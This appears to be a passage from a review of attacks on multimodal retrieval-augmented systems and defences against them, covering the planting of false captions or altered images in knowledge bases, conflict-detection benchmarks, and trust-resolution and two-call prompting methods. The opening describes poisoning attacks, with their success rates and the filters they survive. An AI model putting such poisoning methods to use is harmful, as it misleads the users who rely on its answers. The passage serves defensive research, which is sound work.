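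Yang and colleagues' attack was robust to most of the seven filters they tested, which included clustering, perplexity and cutoffs for unusually high or low similarity scores. They describe it as robust to all seven, but two filters reduced its success. Comparing images with their reports cut the share of questions with a planted entry in the top five from 75.9% to 57.9%, and discarding suspiciously high scores cut the share with one in first place from 32.6% to 25.2%. Both are partial defences at best, and the study doesn't show how many genuine entries they removed.

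### How close is this to a deployed system?

A planted entry competes with more entries in a larger knowledge base. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, measured the effect of size on an attack that plants an altered image and no text. They added the altered images to collections of three sizes, all made up of everyday photographs. The table shows how often the altered image ranked first when the rest of the collection came from COCO.

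| How the system searches | 1,000 entries | 10,000 entries | 30,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.8% | 85.2% | 79.8% |
| Captions by Llama 4 Scout | 81.1% | 65.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIP image embeddings | 88.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% |

With CLIP, the share of questions for which the altered image ranks first falls by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of entries. If that trend continued to a million entries, the altered image would still rank first a little over 40% of the time. The trend may not continue, though, and everyday photographs are weak competition for an image of the bird a question asks about, whereas a real collection might hold hundreds of pictures of that bird.

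A large knowledge base offers less protection against an attacker who knows exactly what the user will send. The knowledge base of 481,782 pairs did almost nothing to stop the mismatched attack, because the attacker had the user's own photograph. It is reasonable to assume that an attacker has the photograph when it is a product shot that shoppers copy from a website, but not when somebody has just taken it with camera glasses.

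Some laboratory conditions make the attack harder than it might be in practice. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the retriever found a relevant entry for every question before the attack. A retriever that often misses the true entry, as SigLIP did, gives planted text less competition. In the smart-glasses benchmark, searching with the whole photograph found the right object only about half the time.

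A model's own knowledge doesn't offer much protection either. Liang and colleagues tested six generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions each could answer correctly without an image. When shown the altered image, the generators switched to the attacker's answer more than 60% of the time on average. This attack also works against a system that ignores uploaders' captions and writes its own, because the system's caption can omit the altered detail.

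None of these tests includes the safeguards between a contributor and a knowledge base. A moderator may reject an edit, another editor may revert it before the system next copies the page, and a pipeline may give an unknown uploader less weight than an established reference work. An attacker who has to get past all of these will succeed less often than one whose entries the researchers have already put in place, though how much the weighting helps is a separate question.

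## Can unreliable text be caught before it shapes the answer?

An operator who can't keep bad text out of a knowledge base can still try to catch it after retrieval. The generator is an obvious place to start because it receives both the image and the text and could flag conflicts between them. Probes have shown that VLM activations contain information about such conflicts, but a model may not use that information when it answers.

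### Noticing that a caption is wrong

Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) tested in *CLASH* whether models report a contradiction between an image and its caption. They took COCO photographs with human-written captions and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to change one object or attribute in each caption. For example, a white cat might become a black cat, and the question would ask what colour the cat is. Each question has four options: the answer in the image, the answer in the caption, a wrong answer found in neither, and "Conflicting information – cannot answer", which is correct. People checked all 1,289 test cases.

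The table shows how often some of the models chose each of three options, in percent. In the remaining cases, the models chose the fourth option or replied in an invalid format.

| Model | Reported the conflict | Image's answer | Caption's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.9 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 52.4 |
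| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.1 | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.6 | 69.6 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5 | 75.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1 | 32.3 | 44.7 |

Popordanoska and colleagues call this ability spontaneous detection, but they prompted the models to choose the conflict option if the image and the description contradicted each other. An ordinary pipeline doesn't include this instruction, so even the two best models might report fewer conflicts in practice.

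A low score in the first column isn't always a problem. Qwen3-VL-30B almost never reported a conflict, but it gave the answer the image supported four times out of five. The model would suit an operator who only wants correct answers about photographs, but it would be nearly useless for finding bad captions.

InstructBLIP's result is less impressive than it looks. When the researchers restored the original captions, the model answered only 42.7% of the questions correctly, perhaps because it chose the conflict option too readily. InternVL 1.5 answered 92.5% correctly. The study gives no such figure for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't show how often they would report a conflict that isn't there.

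Detection also depends on the kind of error. GPT-5 detected 97% of swapped animals and 95% of changed colours, but only 76% of changed numbers. On a separate set of 271 captions with a wrong spatial relation, such as left for right, it detected 68%.

Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's detection rate from 0% to 76.9% on an open-ended version of the test, and its accuracy with true captions barely changed (92.8% before, 91.2% after). However, its accuracy on OK-VQA fell from 60.8% to 43.9%. This drop matters less if an operator uses the tuned model only to check captions and another model to answer questions.

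### Contradictions that take several steps to find

False text in a real product listing may differ from the picture by more than a single word. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 VLMs on nearly 15,000 questions about online listings with inserted errors, such as swapped prices and mismatched brands.

The benchmark has 15 tasks at three levels. Perception tasks need a single skill, such as reading the brand name on a package. Integration tasks combine several skills, for example to decide whether a brand sells the kind of product in the picture. Reasoning tasks also involve rules or intentions. In one, the model decides whether a listing exploits the name of a brand that doesn't make the product.

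The averages below come from the scores for individual tasks, in percent.

| | Perception | Integration | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.8 | 94.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.7 | 66.4 | 59.3 |

These averages fall only at the last step, to reasoning, although Tian and colleagues describe a steady decline from perception to reasoning. The experts' scores follow the same pattern, so the drop is partly because the reasoning tasks are harder. Still, GPT-4.1 trailed the experts by 9.5 points on integration and 18.7 points on reasoning.

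The models averaged 89.6% accuracy on whether a brand sells a type of product and 66.0% on what role a brand plays in a listing. Guessing accounts for some of the difference, because the first task is yes-or-no and the second has four options. The models' scores on a yes-or-no reasoning task, identifying whether a seller had hidden a product's logo, are a clearer sign of weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models at 71.0%, and the open models scored between 58% and 68%. The experts scored 85.2%.

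Asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy only from 49.1% to 50.8% on questions that required applying a rule, and a two-stage prompt raised it to 53.5%. Neither benchmark includes a model released in 2026, so current models may do better.

### Choosing among answers from different sources

Detecting a conflict doesn't show which source is right. In *CoRe-MMRAG*, Tian, Liu and colleagues distinguish conflicts between retrieved material and the model's own knowledge from conflicts between images and text. Both can occur in the same pipeline at once.

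*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) introduces QIMG-7, a benchmark for testing ways of choosing. Its 110 factual questions need answers of several sentences. With each question, the model receives retrieved passages and one retrieved image, but no image from the user. The researchers polluted text by changing at least two facts in a passage while keeping it on topic, so a relevance score wouldn't expose it. They polluted images in seven ways, including false captions, false text written across the picture and images of something else. Combining true or false text with a clean image or one of the seven polluted kinds gives 16 versions of each question.

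Their method, source-aware trust resolution (SATR), needs no training. The best-scoring version, Field-Selector, works in three steps:

1. The model writes one answer from its own knowledge, one from the retrieved text, and one from the text and image together.
2. The model then receives the question, the text, the image's metadata and all three answers. It rates the reliability of the text and proposes which answer to use.
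3. A fixed rule makes the choice. If the model rated the text as conflicting, suspicious or weak, the rule picks the answer from the model's own knowledge. Otherwise it generally follows the proposal.

A judge model compared each answer with trusted evidence and gave it 1 if the evidence supported it, 0.5 for partial support, 0.25 if unsure and 0 for no support. The balanced score is the mean of the scores with clean and polluted text. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

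| Method | Clean text | Polluted text | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge only | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 |
| Text and image together | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

Field-Selector scored 11.7 points higher than using all the evidence. Most of that gain came from judging the text alone. TextTrust is a simpler check in which the model rates the retrieved text without seeing the image or the three answers, and uses the text if it seems trustworthy. It scored only 1.5 points less than Field-Selector, a difference that could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 3.6 points). TextTrust was too cautious, so it missed more than half of the improvement that clean text offered.

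Another simple method, choosing the answer most similar to the other two, scored 0.695, which was no improvement. Two of the three answers draw on the same text, so they probably tend to agree when that text is false. Chen and colleagues' smart-glasses system also balances the model's prior knowledge against retrieved context, then checks whether repeated attempts give consistent answers. This check has the same weakness if every attempt uses the same passage.

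TextTrust rejected the text in every polluted case, which suggests the pollution was easy to spot. Each question had five altered passages, which probably contradicted one another and facts GPT-4o mini had learned in training. A single false passage on an obscure subject would create fewer contradictions to detect.

The results also depend on the model that judges the evidence. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Field-Selector scored 0.611 on clean text and 0.607 on polluted text, so it seems to have discarded nearly all retrieved text, true or false. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Field-Selector lowered the score on polluted text from 0.376 to 0.255, and using all the evidence remained slightly better overall.

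QIMG-7 provides little evidence about comparing text with pixels, because the step that chooses an answer never receives the image itself, and polluted images changed the average score by at most 2.6 points when the text was clean. Falling back on the model's own knowledge can also produce errors. For a question about a man named William Post, Field-Selector rejected the false image but chose an answer with wrong biographical details, and the judge still gave it full marks.

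### What a similarity score can catch

Another check takes less compute because it doesn't need a generator. The operator compares the CLIP embeddings of each image and its caption, and discards pairs whose similarity falls below a cutoff. This should catch text attached to a completely different picture, such as a recipe stored with a photograph of a tower. It is much worse at catching a single wrong detail, because the score reflects the whole caption.

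A toy calculation shows why. Suppose an embedding were simply a list of features, with a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each one absent. A common similarity measure, the cosine, would then be

similarity = shared features / √(features in image · features in caption)

Suppose a photograph has five features: white, fluffy, cat, red and couch. The false caption "a fluffy black cat on a red couch" has five features and shares four of them with the photograph, so its cosine similarity to the photograph is 4/√25, or 0.80. The true caption "a cat on a couch" has two features and shares both, but its similarity is only 2/√10, or 0.63. Any similarity cutoff that rejects the false caption also rejects the true one.

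Real encoders learn unnamed features and weight them unequally, but the overlap in scores that Edemacu and Shokri found suggests that these encoders have the same problem.

The score is even less useful for checking text about something the photograph doesn't show. Changing a building's completion date from 2010 to 2012 should barely affect the score, because neither year is visible. A caption full of names and dates may also score lower than a bland description, so a strict cutoff could remove the most informative text.

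### What citations add for a human checker

When automatic checks fail, a person may have to judge whether the text is reliable, and source attribution can help. The system cites a source document for each sentence of its answer, so a reader who doubts that Frank Gehry designed a tower can open the document and check whether it describes the right building. If the operator has kept the information, the reader can also see who wrote the document and when. If the document is wrong, the operator can correct it and look for other answers that cited it.

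Song, Park and Kim (2026), in *MAVIS*, measured how well such citations support the answers, using 1,000 questions that people had posted on Reddit with a picture. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models each received five retrieved documents per question and wrote answers with citations. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the cited documents supported each sentence. The models scored 67 to 79 out of 100 when the documents were all text and 17 to 53 when they were all images. Every model also scored lower with a mixture of the two than with text alone.

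A reader who follows a citation to an image will often find that the image doesn't show what the sentence claims. Text made this problem worse, lowering the average score for citations to images from 46.9% when all the documents were images to 26.8% when the collection also included text.

Citations can be checked automatically, but small models do this unreliably. Among open models of up to about 11 billion parameters, the best checkers had F1 scores of 53.7 for text and 50.1 for images. GPT-4.1's ratings followed human ratings much more closely, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.90 on the two measures of citation quality.

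Like Ji's claim checker, these scores measure support and not truth, so a sentence copied from a planted record can have a perfect citation.

### Why most flagged entries may be good

Any filter will also flag some good text. When bad text is rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber the real finds. Suppose that 2% of the entries in a knowledge base are bad, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 entries, 200 are bad and 9,800 are good. The filter flags 180 bad entries and 490 good ones, so only 180 of the 670 flagged entries, or about 27%, are bad. In general,

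share of flagged entries that are bad = b · h / (b · h + (1 − b) · f)

where b is the share of all entries that are bad, h is the share of bad entries that the filter catches, and f is the share of good entries that it wrongly flags. To make half of the flagged entries bad, the operator would have to lower f from 5% to about 1.8%.

This filter's usefulness depends on what happens to the flagged entries. Deleting them automatically would remove 490 good entries along with 180 bad ones. A human reviewer could instead read just the 670 flagged entries, rather than all 10,000, and could catch up to 180 of the 200 bad ones.

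The fine-tuned LLaVA model, for example, reported 76.9% of the contradictions. It correctly answered 91.2% of the questions with true captions, so it raised a false alarm on at most 8.8% of them. If 2% of captions were wrong, as few as 15% of its reports of a contradiction might be correct.

The value of SATR also depends on how common bad text is, since the balanced score assumes that half of all questions come with polluted text. If the share is p instead, the expected scores for GPT-4o mini are

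all the evidence: 0.908 − 0.418 · p

Field-Selector: 0.881 − 0.130 · p

Using all the evidence and using Field-Selector give equal results when p is about 9%. At 2%, using all the evidence gives 0.900 and Field-Selector gives 0.878, so the protection does more harm than good on average. An operator might still choose Field-Selector where a false answer does far more harm than a less complete one, as with questions about medicines.

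### When the image cannot confirm the text

The contradictions in CLASH all concern things visible in the photograph. A model that can spot such a contradiction could usually have answered the question without the caption. But operators add text mainly to supply what the image lacks, so the text is most useful where a model can't check it against the image.

The model's own knowledge can sometimes take the image's place, but it has the same limitation. On the QIMG-7 questions from LongFact, a set of broad factual prompts, GPT-4o mini scored 0.97 without any evidence. Ignoring the retrieved text there loses little, because accurate text raised the score by only 0.03. Text helped most and did the most harm on questions about people's lives, where the model scored 0.63 from its own knowledge, 0.86 with accurate text and 0.20 with polluted text. Field-Selector brought the score with polluted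 text back to 0.63, no better than the model's score without retrieval.

Relying on the model's knowledge also fails when that knowledge is out of date. If 8 Spruce Street changes owner, an accurate new record will contradict what the model learned in training, just as a planted record would, so a check based only on the model's knowledge can't distinguish the two.

Other sources can help catch errors in the text, but only if they are independent. Five web pages will agree on a wrong date if they copied it from one another. An operator who knows who wrote an entry and who else can edit it has some evidence about its reliability that neither the image nor the model can provide.

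## Does it help if the model describes the image before it reads the text?

Field-Selector had the model answer from each source separately before it compared the answers. Having the model describe the image before it receives the text can protect its reading of the image in a similar way, because the text can't change a description that is already written, even if the two conflict.

There is some reason to expect that describing the image first would help. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten open VLMs altered pictures, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. The models sometimes answered "yellow", but a simple classifier could read the pictured colour from their early layers almost as accurately when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The models had encoded the correct colour but failed to use it when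 choosing an answer. In that study, though, the conflicting information came from what the models had learned about bananas, not from text in the prompt.

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) had models describe the image before reading supplied text. In their most striking result, GPT-5.1's accuracy with false text rose from 7.9% to 84.2%, though much of that rise had little to do with the text being false.

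### The pictures and the texts

The test has 998 cases. Half use pictures from WHOOPS!, a collection of AI-generated scenes that defy expectations, and half use ordinary photographs from ImageNet. For each unusual picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a reference answer and three one-sentence texts. The true text describes the picture, the false text describes a plausible scene that the picture doesn't show, and the irrelevant text states a fact from another field. The ordinary photographs have the same three kinds of text.

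With the unusual pictures, the false text always supports the common-sense answer. In one case, the reference answer is that salt is going into the coffee, and the false text mentions sugar. With the ordinary photographs, the common-sense answer matches the picture, and the false text contradicts both.

The six models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi-K2.5 and two versions of Qwen3-VL-235B, one of which ("Thinking") reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o mini judged the answers. It gave 1 for a match with the reference answer, 0.5 if the model declined or said it couldn't see clearly, and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the mean of these scores. In a separate call, it judged whether the answer adopted the main claim of the false text. Two rates follow from these judgments:

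text-following rate = (1/N) · sum of F_i

sycophancy rate = (1/N) · sum of F_i · E_i

Here N is the number of cases, F_i is 1 if answer i adopts the false text, and E_i is 1 if the answer scores 0. If six out of ten answers adopt the text and five of those six score 0, the text-following rate is 60% and the sycophancy rate is 50%. With the image and text in one prompt, GPT-5.1 had a text-following rate of 92.0% and a sycophancy rate of 89.0%.

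The judge agreed with human labels on 99.5% of 200 GPT-5.1 answers. But these checks compare the judge with the reference answers, and nobody independently confirmed that the reference answers match the pictures.

### How the two calls work

Lai and Huang call the procedure System-2 Visual Arbitration. In the notation used earlier, V is the image, Q the question and C the text.

1. The model receives V and Q and writes a description, W, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It has instructions to report only what it sees, and to lower its confidence if the picture is blurred or dark.
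2. In a new call, the model receives Q, C and W, but not the image, and writes the answer.

The prompt for the second call says that the model should trust the description over the text if the two conflict and the description's confidence is above 0.7. The model may fall back on the text if the confidence is below 0.4 or if it reported in the first call that it couldn't see the relevant detail. The cutoffs are instructions in ordinary language, so nothing forces the model to apply them.

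The table shows accuracy in percent on the 499 unusual pictures. The model receives no text in the first two columns and the false text in the others. In the joint condition, a single prompt contains everything, plus an instruction to prioritize the image if it conflicts with the text. The firmer version adds that the question is about this specific image and that the text may be wrong.

| Model | Image only | Description only | Joint | Joint, firmer instruction | Two calls, text in both | Full procedure |
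|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 49.7 | 7.9 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 54.9 | 66.7 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 35.9 | 41.7 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 39.7 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 49.3 | 68.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 48.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

The "Description only" column scores W itself as the answer. The full procedure starts from the same descriptions, so the difference between the two columns is the gain from the second call. This gain is 19.7 to 44.1 points, and none of the six confidence intervals includes zero. Part of it may come from turning a long description into a short answer. For example, when the question was about an ancient warrior's equipment, Kimi's description mentioned the electric guitar in the picture and then the spears, swords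 and shields one would expect. The second call reduced this to "electric guitar".

The last two columns show the effect of withholding the text, because both conditions use two calls but only one gives C to the first call. Withholding it raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points and four other models' scores by 3.5 to 8.2 points, but lowered Kimi's by 5.2 points. Even this comparison isn't quite clean, because when the first call received the text, its prompt also encouraged the model to use it to identify objects. Some of GPT-5.1's loss in that condition may come from following that suggestion.

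On average across the six models, the full procedure scored 26.9 points higher than the joint prompt. When both calls received the text, the procedure still scored about 21 points higher. So for most models, having a second call with detailed instructions mattered more than describing the image before reading the text.

Other tests on GPT-5.1 also suggest that the improvement comes from the instructions. In one, the second call included a description of the image, the text and the question, but the model was told only to use its best judgment if there was a conflict. Accuracy was 11.8%, hardly better than with the joint prompt. In another, a single prompt told the model to list what the image shows, list what the text claims, say whether they conflict, and answer for the specific image. Accuracy reached 73.5% without a second call. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy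 to 48.1% but lowered accuracy for three other models, including Gemini, which fell from 66.7% to 46.2%.

### Why Kimi did worse without the text

Lai and Huang suggest that text helps some models make sense of a picture. Even false text can help. For example, a sentence about someone playing a wooden flute may be wrong about the instrument but still direct the model's attention to it.

Kimi also had the least accurate descriptions of the six models. The second call does not receive the image, so after a poor description it must rely mostly on the text and general knowledge. This would explain why Kimi adopted the false text more often under the full procedure (29.1%) than with the joint prompt (23.0%). The explanation is untested, and the study reports no confidence interval for the 5.2-point loss.

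### What the questions actually ask

Many of the questions ask what is usual rather than what the picture shows. One asks which colour is usually at the top of a standard vertical traffic signal. The picture shows a green light at the top, so the reference answer is green, and a model that answers "red" scores 0 even though red is the right answer to the question as worded.

This probably explains much of the low accuracy when models are given only the image, which Lai and Huang take as confirmation that the pictures conflict with common sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 8.6%, and it seems far more likely that it answered the questions as worded than that it misread nine out of ten pictures.

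The next table compares accuracy on the unusual pictures with no text, true text and false text, all with a single prompt. The last two columns give the text-following rate with false text. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No text | True text | False text | Text-following, joint | Text-following, full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 17.8 | 7.9 | 92.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 44.1 | 66.7 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
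| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 22.0 | 41.7 | 54.3 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 29.3 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 9.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 14.2 | 12.8 |

True text lowered accuracy by 8.4 to 13.6 points in GPT-5.1, Gemini and Qwen3-Thinking. This resembles recorruption, in which accurate text makes a model abandon a right answer, but every model except GPT-5.1 scored higher with false text than with either true text or no text. False text should not inform a model better than an accurate description does, so the drop may have another cause.

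The most likely cause is the prompt. The image-only prompt doesn't say what to prioritize, while the joint prompt tells the model to prioritize the image if it conflicts with the text. That instruction leads the model to the green light when the text is false, but it doesn't apply when the text is true, so the model can still answer "red". This doesn't explain why three models scored lower with true text than with no text. Perhaps a sentence that states what is in the picture makes the question look like a request for general knowledge. Lai and Huang also acknowledge that people have not separately checked the true texts.

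The two-call procedure also helps when no falsehood is present. This is expected if the prompt is the cause, because the second prompt includes an instruction to answer about this image and not about what is typical. GPT-5.1 gained 76.3 points over the joint prompt with false text, 61.5 with true text and 49.5 with irrelevant text. The other five models all gained more with true text than with false text, so most of the improvement can't be protection against misinformation.

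The ordinary photographs show the harm more clearly, because in them the usual answer and the pictured answer are mostly the same. GPT-5.1 scored 64.0% on them without text and 39.1% with false text, a loss of about 25 points. Some ambiguity remains. One question asks which pet is often found relaxing on a rug. The reference answer is a shepherd dog, but the false text describes a Persian cat, which is also a good answer.

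### When another model writes the text

GPT-4o produced a second version of 200 cases, 100 of them with unusual pictures. The images and reference answers stayed the same. The table shows accuracy in percent on those 100 cases for the four models tested this way.

| Model | Joint, true text | Joint, false text | Firmer instruction, false text | Full procedure, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93 | 68 | 84 | 85 |
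| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 89 | 80 | 85 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 87 | 84 | 78 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87 | 88 | 83 | 72 |

GPT-5.1's joint score with false text was 68.0%, compared with 7.9% in the main test. Lai and Huang attribute the change to the generator's style. Their test of softer versions of Gemini's original falsehoods shows that style can matter. GPT-5.1 scored 39.1% with hedged sentences ("The scene resembles a woman holding balloons") and 48.3% with short plain ones, compared with 7.9% with the original full sentences, which were longer and more often made explicit claims about the image. Zhang and colleagues had also found that GPT-4o's resistance to a false answer depended heavily on the style of the argument for it.

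However, GPT-5.1's score with true text changed even more, from 17.8% to 93%. Rephrasing an accurate sentence is unlikely to raise the score by 75 points. The description of this control doesn't specify whether the questions stayed the same, and GPT-4o may have rewritten them to ask about the picture directly. That would explain why all four models did so well.

On these cases the full procedure raised GPT-5.1's score by 17 points, and the firmer instruction raised it by 16 with a single call. For the other three models the full procedure did worse than the ordinary joint prompt, by 4 points for Gemini and 16 for Kimi and Qwen3-Instruct. With 100 pictures, differences of a few points could be chance, but a difference of 16 probably isn't.

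The rise from 7.9% to 84.2% is therefore a poor guide to what an operator would gain. It comes from the most susceptible model, on questions that penalize a literal reading, with false text from one generator. False text lowered GPT-5.1's score by about 18 points on the unusual pictures (compared with no text), 25 on the ordinary ones, and 25 on GPT-4o's version (compared with true text). GPT-5.1 more realistically had about 20 points to recover, and several other models seem to have had much less. Lai and Huang advise operators to test both arrangements on a small sample of their own text, with their own model, before choosing one.

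### What the second call costs

The full procedure took about 1.5 times as long as the joint prompt. An operator could save time by using it only for questions that need it, but those questions are hard to identify. Lai and Huang tried a simple router for this on five of the models, with both kinds of picture and all three kinds of text. The router averaged 71.3%, while using the full procedure every time averaged 75.3%. A perfect choice for each case would have reached 82.2%.

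A less visible drawback is lost detail, since the second call works from words alone. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. A VLM described each image, and a language model answered from the description. Scores were 9.2% to 16.4% lower than when answering from the image for strong proprietary models, and 11% to 32.4% lower for open models. Models within about one point of each other on ordinary image questions differed by as much as 32% on this test, so a good score on image questions doesn't guarantee good descriptions.

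The loss should be smaller when the describing model knows the question, as it does in the two-call procedure, but it doesn't disappear. With the joint prompt, Qwen3-Instruct correctly reported a screwdriver and a rabbit-shaped tag, but with two calls it said that no tool was visible and that the tag was rectangular or square. An operator could include the image in the second call too, but the model would then see the image and the text together again.

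### When the image should not win

Every condition described so far counts the answer shown in the image as correct. But when a blurred photograph of a page comes with a clear transcription, a model should favor the text.

Models already rely less on an image or passage, to some extent, when it is degraded. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four open VLMs 2,765 images with passages that supported a different answer. They then blurred the image, replaced random words in the passage, or did both. Blurring the image moved all four models toward the text's answer, and replacing words in the passage moved them toward the image's. On scanned documents, mild blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from mostly following the image to mostly following the text, because blur destroys fine print first.

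Basavaraj R M and Chandel used a weighted sum of the evidence from each source to describe how models weigh false documents, and Barua and colleagues used the same kind of sum here. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one source degraded and tested them on cases with both degraded. The sum accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that follows whichever source the model is more confident in accounted for only 45% to 61%. So these models blend the two sources, and an image loses influence gradually as it is blurred. A standing instruction to prefer the image would interfere with this gradual adjustment.

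In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested six other open models and found that the size of the shift also depends on the task. When the image showed a written arithmetic problem and the text gave a different one, five of the six moved away from degraded text more strongly than from a degraded image. With charts and written reports, all six moved away from the degraded image more strongly, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An operator can't assume that a model that discounts blurred charts will discount a blurred page of text equally well.

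The confidence rule in the two-call procedure is meant to handle blurred images, but it works only if the model gives them low confidence scores. When Lai and Huang varied a single cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the fact, any value up to 0.85 gave nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that Claude's scores were rarely below 0.85. They didn't test deliberately blurred images.

Confidence in what an image shows doesn't help against a fake, which can be perfectly sharp. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and made 1,200 synthetic counterparts with six image generators. GPT-5.1, two Gemini 3 models and Qwen3-VL-235B never labeled a real photograph fake, but on average the models caught only 5.9% of the pictures from the generator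 that fooled them most, Gemini-3-Pro-Image. People did no better than chance on the same pictures, at 48.5%. A pipeline that always gives the image priority over text would decide such a dispute in favor of whoever made the fake, even if an accurate delivery record contradicted it.

The WHOOPS! pictures are synthetic, and the second call's prompt instructs the model to accept visual abnormalities. That suits a test where the picture is correct by definition. Outside the test, an ordinary description beside a very strange picture may be a sign that somebody has altered the picture, and Lai and Huang note that a system might do better to report the disagreement or ask for clarification. They didn't score either response as a success, so a model that flagged the conflict and declined to answer got at most half marks.

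## Can a model be trained or steered to discount misleading text?

The two-call procedure changes only the model's input. Anyone with an open model's weights can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of new examples, some of which can include misleading text. Steering keeps the weights fixed and changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, as it answers. Either method can overcorrect, so that the model discounts accurate text as well as misleading text.

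### Training on retrieved text that did not help

In *SURf*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 on both helpful and unhelpful retrieved material. They started with 60,000 wrong answers the model gave to questions from its training data. For each question, they retrieved captioned images similar to the photograph and let the model try again. A captioned image counted as helpful if the answer improved, and as unhelpful if it stayed the same or got worse. They kept the most similar image of each kind, so that the unhelpful ones would be hard to recognize. Filtering left 2,000 training examples, and training took an hour on eight graphics processors.

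To test the result, they kept the best match for each photograph and added captioned images from far down the search ranking. With images from around the millionth place, the 7B model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.7% to 75.6% without the training and from 83.5% to 80.9% with it. The trained model's 80.9% was slightly below the original model's accuracy with no retrieval (81.5%). On COCO captions, the CIDEr score fell by 6.2 points without the training and by 2.9 with it.

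The benefit carried over to several tasks, including describing photographs and naming the emotion in a picture. It's less clear that the benefit would carry over to false text. Captions of very different photographs are easy to dismiss. The model also trained only on questions it had already got wrong, so it never trained on a text that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### Judging each item before answering

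SURf's training rewards only the final answer, so the model gets no direct signal about which retrieved item was at fault. In *VaccineRAG*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the assessment of each item explicit. (This group is separate from the Sun groups behind SURf and the OCR tests.) The dataset has about 10,000 examples built from WebQA, each with a question and around five retrieved images and passages, of which fewer than two were helpful on average. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each item, an explanation of why it did or didn't help, and a conclusion. People checked the cases where GPT-4o's verdict differed from WebQA's label.

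After a short round of fine-tuning to teach the format, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. There are three scores:

- Format is 1 if the response follows the template and 0 otherwise.
- Helpfulness is the share of retrieved items that the model judged correctly.
- Conclusion is the share of items that the conclusion treats consistently with those judgments, citing the ones the model called helpful and no others.

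The usual method adds the scores and applies the total to every word of the response. VaccineRAG applies the helpfulness score only to the analysis and the conclusion score only to the conclusion, so a good analysis still earns credit even if the conclusion is poor. None of the three scores measures whether the final answer is right.

The table shows scores out of 100 on 858 WebQA questions, as judged by GPT-4o. Each model received the helpful items, either alone or with five unhelpful ones. "Final answers" means SURf-style training without the written analysis.

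| Model | Training | Helpful items only | Five unhelpful items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 46.8 | 37.3 |
| | Final answers | 49.5 | 42.1 |
| | VaccineRAG | 58.9 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 62.4 | 51.8 |
| | Final answers | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| | VaccineRAG | 66.3 | 63.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | None | 62.3 | 55.0 |
| | Final answers | 49.0 | 44.5 |
| | VaccineRAG | 64.2 | 60.4 |

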